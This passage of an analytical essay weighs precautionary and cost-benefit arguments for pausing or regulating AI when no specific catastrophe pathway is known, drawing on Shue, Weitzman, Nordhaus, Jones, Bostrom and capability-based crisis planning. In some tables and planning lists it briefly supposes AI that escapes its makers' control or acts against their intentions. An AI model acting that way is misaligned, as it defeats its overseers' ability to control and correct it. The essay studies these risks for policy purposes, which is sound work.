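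A regulator who understood this mechanism in advance could have watched its conditions build up by measuring reserves, without needing to predict the shock. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden change in the economy. A generic mechanism can therefore meet Shue's requirement if people understand how it leads to massive loss and can measure how close the system is to that point.

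None of the generic mechanisms discussed so far clearly does this for AI:

| Mechanism | Do people understand it? | Can they see its conditions accumulating? | Would the loss be massive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many services depend on the same model | Yes | Partly, by counting services with no substitute | Only if essential services stopped for a long time |
| Institutions receive more work than they can handle | Yes | Yes, from caseloads and delays | Not by itself |
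| Repeated shocks wear down society's resilience | In outline | Hardly, without an agreed measure of resilience | Yes, if society collapsed |
| Institutions stop needing people's work | In outline | Partly, from the share of work that AI does | Yes, if people lost their influence for good |

Overload and shared dependence are well understood, but they usually lead to harm that people can repair. The declining resilience that Kasirzadeh describes and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could both end in massive loss, but nobody has established that the later steps in either process would follow from the earlier ones. The size and speed of the change are not themselves a mechanism, so on their own they fail Shue's requirement outright.

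Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. If they succeeded, the answers in the table could change. A government could, for example, cut off the shared model in a few hospitals for a day and record how many operations went ahead. That would test the conditions for a cascade without guessing what might cause one.

A defender might object that Shue asks too much. People often understand a new technology's dangers only after it has done harm, and some harms leave nobody to learn from them. Factory inspectors were right to warn about asbestos before anyone knew how it caused cancer, although they had sick workers as evidence. If a plausible mechanism were enough, the table's last two would pass, but so would many fears that turn out to be groundless, which Shue designed the requirement to exclude.

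### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid everything, including precaution. A government that must avoid any risk of mass death could neither approve a new vaccine, because it might have an unknown side effect, nor ban it, because an epidemic might follow.

Taleb and colleagues respond by restricting the precautionary principle to risks of ruin. They point out that people accept some risk when they cross the road, but one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everyone else. Their principle gives a clear answer when only one option could lead to ruin. It also helps that they prefer removing threats to adding interventions, and they recommend barriers that keep a failure from spreading.

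Their answer fails if every option could lead to ruin. Cowen thinks AI may protect humanity from other existential risks, so a ban might be fatal too. Suppose continued development has a 10 per cent chance of ruin and a pause has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If ruin is an infinite loss, both options have an infinite expected loss, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Nearly everyone would prefer the smaller chance, but that requires comparing probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

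*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a similar objection to Shue, who by 2018 had recast his argument in Rawls's terms. Rawls's imaginary people choose once between well-defined options, whereas in climate policy many governments make many choices, and nobody knows in detail what a world energy system without carbon emissions would look like. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement causes 31 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, more than generating electricity does, and fertiliser made from ammonia feeds much of the world. A country that gave up fossil fuels before it had substitutes could go hungry, so treating one catastrophe as too urgent for any delay may leave no time to avoid another.

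Shue can correctly answer that his condition about costs already rules out such a policy. But judging the costs then becomes a large part of the decision, and this is the weighing of risks that Steigleder and colleagues say nobody can avoid. They go too far, though, in recommending that the argument from catastrophe be given up altogether, because a principle can help identify which dangers deserve urgent attention even if it doesn't determine the policy.

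The options in AI policy are at least as vague. A "pause" could apply to one company, one country or the whole world, and it could stop the training of new models or only their release. Steigleder and colleagues worry that polluting factories will move to countries with weaker climate rules, and AI developers could likewise move to countries with weaker AI rules. A government that paused alone might bear the burdens of precaution while the danger grew elsewhere.

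Both sides should face the same standard of evidence. If defenders of a pause may appeal to AI dangers that nobody can describe, their opponents may do the same with the dangers of pausing. If only dangers with a known mechanism count, the opponents may have the easier task, because they can easily explain how a patient dies when a treatment arrives a year late. In Germany, too, the deaths caused by closing reactors came from coal smoke, whose effects doctors had understood for decades.

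### Imaginary horrors

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet, however unlikely God is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that this reasoning equally supports belief in any other god who promises an infinite reward, including one who punishes Pascal's followers. Critics see the same flaw in precaution against unlikely catastrophes. If imagining a catastrophe were enough to justify precaution, one person could oppose the next AI model because it might attract hostile aliens, and another could demand it because humanity might need its help to fight them.

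Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody has to take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since any harm it did would stay in Loch Ness. This reply works only for local threats. Against the fear that scratching one's nose might somehow end life on Earth, they argue that life has already survived trillions of such small disturbances. AI has no comparable record, so neither reply rules out precautions against an invented global AI threat. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would rule them out, but people disagree about what is realistic. Shue gives them something more definite to check, namely the mechanism and signs of the conditions for it.

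The disruption argument is stronger than Pascal's wager because its defenders usually think the chance of disaster is substantial rather than tiny. But they have difficulty supporting that belief without describing a disaster.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency wards examine many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a heart attack does far more harm than examining a healthy person. Price concludes that those who dismiss existential risk from AI should bear a heavier burden of proof than those who worry about it. He wrote the essay partly in reply to a *Nature* editorial that called such worries "fearmongering".

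The acceptable level of risk is harder to settle. NASA managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle flights. The physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the actual risk nearer to 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. A strictly proportional rule would be far more demanding. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a crew of seven is acceptable, an equal expected loss for 8 billion people would require a chance below 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that any major technology is that safe, so such a rule would raise the Pascal problem again.

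Price mostly avoids this problem because his rule is about which risks to take seriously. He recommends that experts from different fields work together on both the immediate and the long-term dangers of AI, which is less burdensome than a ban. A small chance of disaster can justify an investigation without justifying a halt to development. His rule therefore supports the modest conclusion that AI deserves attention, which Ngo and AI Impacts drew from the scale of disruption, but it doesn't establish the fifth premise.

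His main example also supports specific warnings. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch in January 1986 because cold weather had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had foreseen a seal failure six months earlier. When the forecast for launch day was below freezing, they argued for hours that NASA should wait. They understood the mechanism, the conditions for failure were present, and NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day. If they had said only that the shuttle was large and complicated, NASA could have given the same answer on every launch day, whatever the weather.

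### One decision or a thousand

Vredenburgh raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI systems, and each adds an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers one release at a time will find a tiny risk and a real benefit in each, and approve them all. Together they carry a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a regulator who considered the whole set would want to be cautious.

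Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma's work, Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to judge each release alone or all of them together. No single release takes the total from safe to dangerous, because the boundary is vague and each step is small. She expects politicians to choose the narrow view, as they often have with climate change. The remaining hope is that an accident will frighten people into acting, which is a poor substitute because declining resilience may cause no accident until it is too late. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak so that an accident would happen would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

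The problem affects both threat models and the disruption argument, but defenders of the disruption argument have a partial answer because they already focus on the total change. They could propose a limit on that total, as governments did with global warming, but someone would still have to decide which company's next release would exceed it.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Decision theorists usually start with a complete list of the ways the world might be, but someone who fears an unknown pathway is worried about what the list leaves out. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add one unlabelled state for "none of the above". They give every state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully the decision-maker counts it as possible. These degrees are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1.

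Nobody can know how well each option would do in a state that nobody has described, so Dominitz and Manski require the decision-maker only to set limits on how much better one option might do than the other in that state.

Suppose a government can release an AI model or delay it, and has listed two possible states. After weighting each state by its degree of membership, release is better by 15 in one and worse by 5 in the other, so it leads by 10 overall. The government thinks delay would do better by between 5 and 100 in the unlisted state, and gives that state a degree of membership of 0.2. After weighting, delay is better there by between 1 and 20.

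If the government adds up the weighted results, it cannot rank the options, because release might still lead by 9 or might fall behind by 10. Delay would win for certain only if:

degree of the unlisted state × smallest advantage of delay there > lead of release in the listed states

The government might instead choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, as the coastal town did with its sea wall. The largest regret from delaying is 15, if the first listed state is true, and the largest from releasing is 20, in the unlisted state. Under this rule the government should delay, even though release looked better in the states it could describe.

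This is a respectable way to justify precaution without identifying a pathway, but it assumes that delay does better in the unlisted state. Dominitz and Manski take the idea from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who considered a choice between a well-understood option and one open to "unfavorable surprises". But surprises can also be favourable. If the unlisted state could as easily favour release by 100 as delay by 100, the largest possible regret is 20 for both options, and the unlisted state no longer gives a reason to prefer delay.

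Delay also has to be the familiar option. That is plausible for a single year, when schools and courts would keep using models they already know, but much less plausible for a thirty-year ban, which would lead to a world that nobody has experienced either. Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions may be the safe option in climate policy, but Steigleder and colleagues would object that such cuts could also bring unpleasant surprises.

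A defender of the disruption argument therefore needs some reason to expect the unlisted effects of AI to be mostly bad. The size and speed of the change don't provide one, as the example of the cheap cancer cure showed, but a generic mechanism can. For example, if a hospital has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand, a sudden change in how its AI model behaves is more likely to harm patients than to help them, whatever caused the change.

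## Weighing a catastrophe that no one can describe

Even if a generic mechanism gives reason to expect the unknown effects of AI to be mostly bad, a government still has to decide how much to sacrifice to avoid them, and a small reason for worry may justify only a small sacrifice.

### The break-even rule

On average, a precaution prevents more loss than it costs when:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, C is the cost of the precaution, and e is the precaution's effectiveness, meaning the share of the risk it would remove.

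Suppose a precaution costs 1 per cent of a year's output and the catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 100 years' output. That estimate of the loss is reasonable. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is more than 100 times the country's yearly output per person. The precaution is then worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the initial probability has to exceed only 0.1 per cent, but if it removes a thousandth, the probability has to exceed 10 per cent.

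A precaution's effectiveness can also be negative. If a pause lets less careful developers take the lead and so raises the risk, no probability of catastrophe can justify it, and the more probable the catastrophe, the more harm the pause does.

People who distrust threat models usually argue about p, but the lack of a threat model makes e harder to estimate than p. The total probability of catastrophe is the same however it divides among the possible routes. Effectiveness is an average over those routes, so it changes with the division. Suppose a one-year delay would have these effects:

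| If all the risk came from | What happens during the year | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who make pathogens | Governments tighten checks on the sale of DNA | 20% |
| Competition that replaces people | Nothing, and the competition then resumes | 0% |
| AI that escapes its makers' control | Less careful developers catch up | −10% |

Two people could agree that the total risk is 10 per cent and still disagree about whether the delay helps. The delay removes about 3 per cent of the total risk if each route carries a third of it, but does harm if nearly all the risk comes from loss of control.

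Estimates of p differ, but often by less than one might expect. The critic who found most arguments for doom bad or weak still put its probability at 2 to 20 per cent, while Alexander put the probability of extinction at 33 per cent. Someone who accepts such figures can conclude that the danger is large enough to justify an effective precaution, but still doesn't know which precaution would be effective.

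### How ignorance fattens the tail

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) seems to offer a way around this difficulty. His "dismal theorem" implies that when people have too little experience of extreme outcomes, those outcomes can dominate the calculation, however improbable they are.

Suppose an economist uses a bell curve to describe how much people might consume in the distant future. If the curve's standard deviation is known to be 1, the chance of an outcome at least 5 units below the average is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose the economist doesn't know the standard deviation and thinks 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. The average standard deviation is still 1, but the chance of an outcome that bad rises to about one in 4,700, some 750 times as high. Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility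 that the world is more variable than expected.

Weitzman considers an economist who must infer the standard deviation from limited observations and rules out no value in advance. Averaging over all the possible values turns the bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays fat with any finite amount because disasters are too rare to provide many observations.

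Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If risk aversion is 2, a common value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Weitzman measures consumption by its logarithm, so a fall of x leaves people with 1/eˣ of what they had and makes an extra unit e²ˣ times as valuable.

To find the average value of an extra unit, one multiplies its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome. Suppose the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/x⁵, which is a fat tail. The product is:

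e²ˣ ÷ x⁵

The product is about 7 when x is 5, about 4,850 when x is 10 and about 74 billion when x is 20. It keeps growing as x increases, so the average is infinite. If the probability shrank as quickly as it does in a bell curve, the product would soon fall towards zero and the average would be finite.

A fall of 10 would leave people with one 22,000th of their present consumption, on which nobody could live. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum below which civilisation ends, and ties it to the value people put on avoiding that outcome, which he calls λ. This makes the average finite, but the average still grows without limit as λ grows, and nobody knows how large λ is. In one example λ is 1,000, so a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth a share of a year's consumption 1,000 times as large. People would then give up 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a catastrophe with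 a probability of 0.5 per cent. His formula gives 33 per cent if λ is 100, and 98 per cent if it is 10,000.

Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle". Like the disruption argument, it makes limited experience a reason for caution and doesn't require a description of the catastrophe. He lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers to which the theorem might apply, though he found climate change more worrying. But his example assumes that the payment prevents the catastrophe. If the payment removed only a thousandth of the risk, people with a λ of 1,000 would pay about 0.5 per cent of their consumption instead of 83 per cent.

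### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that extreme outcomes can matter enormously but argues that the theorem needs special conditions. A fat tail alone isn't enough. In his simplified version, the probability of a collapse in consumption follows a power law, and a number k expresses how quickly that probability shrinks. The average value of an extra unit is infinite only if:

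risk aversion > 1 + k

Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 per cent and about 2.4 for the worst falls. For Weitzman's argument to hold, risk aversion would have to exceed 5.2 on the first estimate or 3.4 on the second, but Weitzman suggests a value of 2. The test is not decisive, because Weitzman applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, which makes a total collapse much more probable. The test also relies on data from single countries, which can import food or send people abroad in a crisis, as the whole world could not.

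Nordhaus also objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that held this view would spend most of its income to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros.

His most damaging point for the disruption argument is that the theorem does not account for policy. Suppose the expected loss from asteroids comes almost entirely from impacts too large to stop. Those impacts would dominate any estimate of the danger but have no bearing on what to do, because they would happen under every policy. In the break-even rule, p × L can be enormous while e is zero.

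Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that real people would not pay an infinite amount and that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting the loss. But the answer then depends on the limit they choose, as the values of λ show. He thinks those who assume thin tails should have to defend doing so. If a policymaker thinks fat and thin tails are equally likely, a sensible policy gives more weight to the fat one, just as a homeowner who hears conflicting advice about fire insurance has reason to buy it.

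That is a good answer about the size of a danger, but it mostly doesn't answer the objection about policy. A homeowner with fire insurance knows the insurer will pay if the house burns down, whereas a government that pauses AI development doesn't know what protection it will get. This uncertainty is smaller for climate change, because the people debating it knew that lower emissions would reduce warming. Weitzman claimed only that fat tails favour stronger action, and admitted that they don't determine how much stronger.

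### When the gains also have a fat tail

The uncertainty that fattens the tail of possible losses may also fatten the tail of possible gains. In Weitzman's example the two tails are equally fat, so expected future consumption is also infinite. Risk aversion determines which tail dominates. If it is above 1, extreme wealth adds little to people's welfare, so the average outcome is infinitely bad. If it is below 1, extreme wealth adds so much that the average outcome is infinitely good.

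Most economists put risk aversion at 1 or higher, which favours the pessimist. But AI's largest gains may not be in consumption. If AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise end civilisation, refusing it would also carry a fat tail of losses. Weitzman raises the same problem in climate policy, where remedies such as nuclear power and reflecting sunlight carry their own extreme risks. The theorem cannot rank two options that both carry unlimited expected losses, and the principle of Taleb and colleagues has the same limitation.

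### The value of waiting

Another argument for precaution doesn't depend on infinite losses. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its effects, postponing it has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. For example, waiting a year before flooding a valley to make a reservoir keeps both options open, because the flooding would be hard to undo.

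Suppose a company could let anyone download its AI model, after which nobody could recall it. Release this year brings a gain of 10. From next year on, there is an 80 per cent chance that the model turns out harmless and brings a further 50, and a 20 per cent chance that it turns out harmful and causes a loss of 150. Releasing it now is worth:

10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 20

That is better than never releasing the model. But if the company waits a year and learns whether the model is harmless, it can release it only in that case, which is worth an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40. Waiting is therefore better still, even though the company cares only about the average result.

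| Can the company recall the model? | Does it learn the truth within the year? | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | 40 |
| No | No | 20 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 40 |

Waiting is worse than releasing the model if the company learns nothing during the year, or if it can withdraw the model when trouble appears. Someone who defends a delay on these grounds has to argue that the harm is irreversible and that the delay will reveal it in time. A threat model helps to support both claims. A laboratory can find out within a year whether an AI model helps novices make a pathogen, but it is much less clear what to measure if the feared harm is "disruption".

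Precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman notes that money spent on unneeded clean energy is as hard to recover as carbon dioxide is to remove. A pause on AI could break up research teams or become politically impossible to end. If so, waiting before starting one would also have value.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. "Disaster" covers harms as different as disinformation and cyberattacks, so they don't need to specify a pathway. They do make several assumptions about it:

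- The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's capabilities.
- Some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it after a disaster.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.
- Society cares only about average outcomes and values future output less than present output.

Under these assumptions, the sectors should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with those where it could do the least damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and any disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40 years.

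The old technology in this example improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the last sector should adopt it after about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, the last sector should wait almost 60. At the faster rate, the first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18, because it pulls ahead of the old technology more quickly. After a little over two decades, though, fewer sectors should be using it than if it improved at the slower rate.

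This happens because irreversible damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at a rate g for ever has a present value of:

1 ÷ (0.04 − g)

That is about 71 if the loss grows by 2.6 per cent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent, so permanent damage counts seven times as heavily with the faster technology. By contrast, a sector that waits a year loses only that year's benefit, which is small compared with all its later gains.

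This result gives the most precise support for the idea that speed itself is a reason for caution, but it depends on the damage being large. In the example, the damage from a disaster is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is instead a reason for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer.

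Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption about learning, because people may discover a technology's harms only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each. Without learning, AI would be worth using only if the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. But if full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop, it is worth trying if the chance is below 40 per cent. Between 25 and 40 per cent, people accept an average loss in the first period in return for what they learn.

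Gans finds that when people cannot stop using the technology, they should often begin with partial use. Both papers can be right about different dangers. Schools can discover by trial whether a chatbot makes pupils lazy, and stop using it if it does, but nobody can learn from a trial that kills everyone. A government needs at least a rough description of the harm to decide which model applies.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Imposing the same tax on its use in every sector would slow everyone down, but it would make the most dangerous sectors wait longest only if the companies in them also had the most to lose. Regulators can do better by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage, but they have to know which sectors those are.

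### What a pause in development would cost

Acemoglu and Lensman's result is about adopting a technology, not developing it. In their model, the technology keeps improving while a sector waits, so a sector that waits ten years gets a version with ten more years of improvement. A pause in development delays the improvement itself, so it gives up much more of the technology's benefits.

Suppose a one-year pause means that the economy grows by 2 per cent for one more year before it switches to the faster rate. With Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate, the cost of the pause is:

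| Growth with AI | Cost of the pause, in years of today's output | Value of all future output, in the same units | p × e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.4 | 71 | 0.6% |
| 3.8% | 8.9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The last column shows the pause's break-even point, assuming a catastrophe would destroy all future output. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, the catastrophe would need a probability of about 6 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second. Some people who worry about AI give higher figures, so the pause is not absurd. But a probability of 0.1 per cent, which would justify a precaution costing 1 per cent of a year's output, is far too low to justify the pause.

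A comparison in lives gives a similar threshold. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would result in the deaths of about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, so p × e would have to exceed 0.8 per cent. If AI could prevent only a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.08 per cent. Neither figure includes people who are not yet born.

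### How much risk growth is worth

The calculation in terms of output treats every extra dollar as equally valuable. Jones (2025) shows how much this assumption matters in slides that summarise his paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. He asks what one-time chance of AI killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer is about one in three if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare (a risk aversion of 1), but 2 per cent or less if risk aversion is 2 or 3.

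A simplified example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of welfare and death is worth 0. With a risk aversion of 1, welfare is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which income grows. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare is 7 minus 1 divided by that factor, so it can never reach 7.

| Income rises | Welfare, risk aversion 1 | Acceptable risk | Welfare, risk aversion 2 | Acceptable risk |
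|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 100-fold | 10.6 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |

In the second case, a person who is already ten times as rich gains almost nothing from becoming a hundred times as rich. Jones says that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television. His own figures come from a model of economic growth, and his limit for a risk aversion of 2 is far lower than the one in the example.

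This supports precaution, because wealth alone cannot justify much risk. But Jones finds that if AI also cures diseases and halves the death rate, even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a 25 per cent chance of extinction. For someone alive today, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so only the total risk of death matters. The strongest case against delay therefore rests on medical progress rather than on economic growth alone.

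Jones begins his work on how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5 per cent of output a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

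Spending 5 per cent a year for twenty years equals a full year's output, so the figure assumes that the money removes the entire risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify about 0.5 per cent a year. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

The best amount to spend there also depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, describes one of Jones's scenarios in which the best amount is about four times the American defence budget. If the risk is half as large, the best amount is 8.3 per cent of output a year. If the spending removes 20 per cent of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9 per cent.

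These results support large safety budgets more directly than they support a pause. Spending on research or pathogen defences doesn't require anyone to give up AI's benefits, so C is only the money spent. Jones has to guess how effective that spending would be, and he admits, according to DT Next, that the question at first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics.

### The cost of delay for people alive today

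The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most forceful case that delay is expensive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die without some way to stop ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it now would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below:

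1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

This figure depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, as Bostrom does in some of his other calculations, the limit falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. With the same discount rate, it rises to 72 per cent if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

The choice is usually between now and later, not between now and never. In Bostrom's basic model, each year of waiting lets researchers reduce the risk by a fixed proportion, while some people die who might have lived for centuries. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

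(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and r is the speed at which the risk falls. Without discounting, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay if it starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
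| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

When research makes little progress, launching at once is the best choice in the model even if the risk is 50 per cent, because waiting achieves so little. The speed of research, r, plays the same role here that effectiveness plays in the break-even rule, and it is just as hard to estimate without knowing what the researchers are trying to prevent.

Bostrom thinks r will be highest just after a company has built a system capable of superintelligence but before its release, because researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing about it. He therefore favours fast development followed by a pause of months or a few years. This is nearly the opposite of pausing now because society is changing too quickly. An early pause, he warns, could use up public patience before the dangerous period, push work into military programmes, or let faster chips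 accumulate so that progress is more explosive when it resumes. Each of these would make the pause less effective and might make it counterproductive. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The model leaves out everyone not yet born. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would defend this standpoint only as one part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one overall. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this defence inadequate, because policymakers may act on the paper before anyone writes the sequel about future generations. He adds that most people would refuse a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. Calculating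 average lifespans does not resolve the objection about consent. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life.

Counting future generations can change the result. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans, so the only reason to hurry is that other dangers might destroy humanity first. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would end them. If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent. With the same figures, the best delay for people alive today was 8 months. But waiting 29 years is worthwhile only if research keeps reducing the risk for that long. If progress stopped, each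 further year of delay would add to the danger from other causes without making AI safer.

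## Which precautions can be justified without a threat model

Delay is only one of the precautions open to a government, and among the most expensive. A government that doesn't know how AI might cause a catastrophe can also require companies to share information, prepare its emergency services or keep spare equipment ready. Some of these measures require much less knowledge of the danger than others:

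| Precaution | What a government has to know first | What people give up | What it helps against | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and disclosure | What to measure | Staff time and some trade secrets | Harms with early signs | Published details can help attackers |
| Emergency capacity | Which kinds of crisis to rehearse | Public money | Sudden harms that people can contain | A government could abuse its emergency powers |
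| Resilient infrastructure | Which services people can't do without | Money for spares and upgrades | Outages and attacks from many causes | Hurried upgrades cause outages |
| Ability to halt | What to switch off, and who decides | Little until someone uses it | Failures that end when a system stops | Attackers could use the switch too |
| Slower pace | That the harm grows with speed | Some of AI's benefits, or years of waiting for them | Changes that outrun the response | Rivals may take the lead |
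| Ban | Which systems are dangerous, and that the ban will hold | All the benefits of those systems | Harms that only those systems could do | Development may continue in secret |

The measures near the top have small downsides and help with many kinds of problems, so they can be worthwhile even against a danger that is improbable and poorly understood. A ban helps only if it covers the right systems, and it gives up any good the banned systems would have done.

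### Monitoring and disclosure

Even a duty to report accidents requires someone to decide what counts as an accident. If hospitals report deaths but not staff dismissals, a regulator may learn about a faulty AI model only after it has harmed patients. Reports of dismissals could have shown earlier that nobody was left to do the work by hand. To decide what hospitals must report, the regulator therefore needs at least a generic mechanism for how AI could cause harm, though not a full pathway.

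In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor include accident reports, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers among the "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. They also want governments to count better evidence as a benefit when they compare policies. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of a catastrophically misaligned AI, one that acts against its makers' intentions, is uncertain in the same way, so research may show that the true risk is zero. But research may also show that the risk is real, in which case monitoring would have supplied the threat model that more expensive precautions need.

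An incident report achieves little if the agency that receives it can't respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticizes new laws on AI incidents for assuming that governments can trace, contain and repair the harm. It proposes a way to find out what a government would need in order to do so.

### Planning for many crises at once

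An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people who spread a virus without having symptoms, so they were of little use against Covid. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should stop preparing for the likeliest crisis and ask which abilities would help in many different ones. The method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. They adapt it to AI in five steps:

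1. Choose the kinds of crisis to plan for. They chose biological disasters, cyber incidents, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power.
2. Pick three two-way distinctions for each kind and look for a scenario that fits each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If several fit, take the most severe.
3. List what a government might have to do, always as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". Their list has 65 of these capabilities.
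4. Rate each capability in each scenario. Would the government need it? Could it improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? How well would it work, and how much harm would it do to others?
5. Choose a decision rule and see which capabilities satisfy it in the most scenarios.

For biological disasters, the three distinctions are whether someone intends the harm, whether that person has permission to use the AI for this purpose, and whether few or many people have access to it. For example, an authorised researcher might cause an outbreak by accident, or terrorists could use a model that anyone can download. Working through the combinations keeps planners from focusing on one threat and neglecting the others, as happened in the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism.

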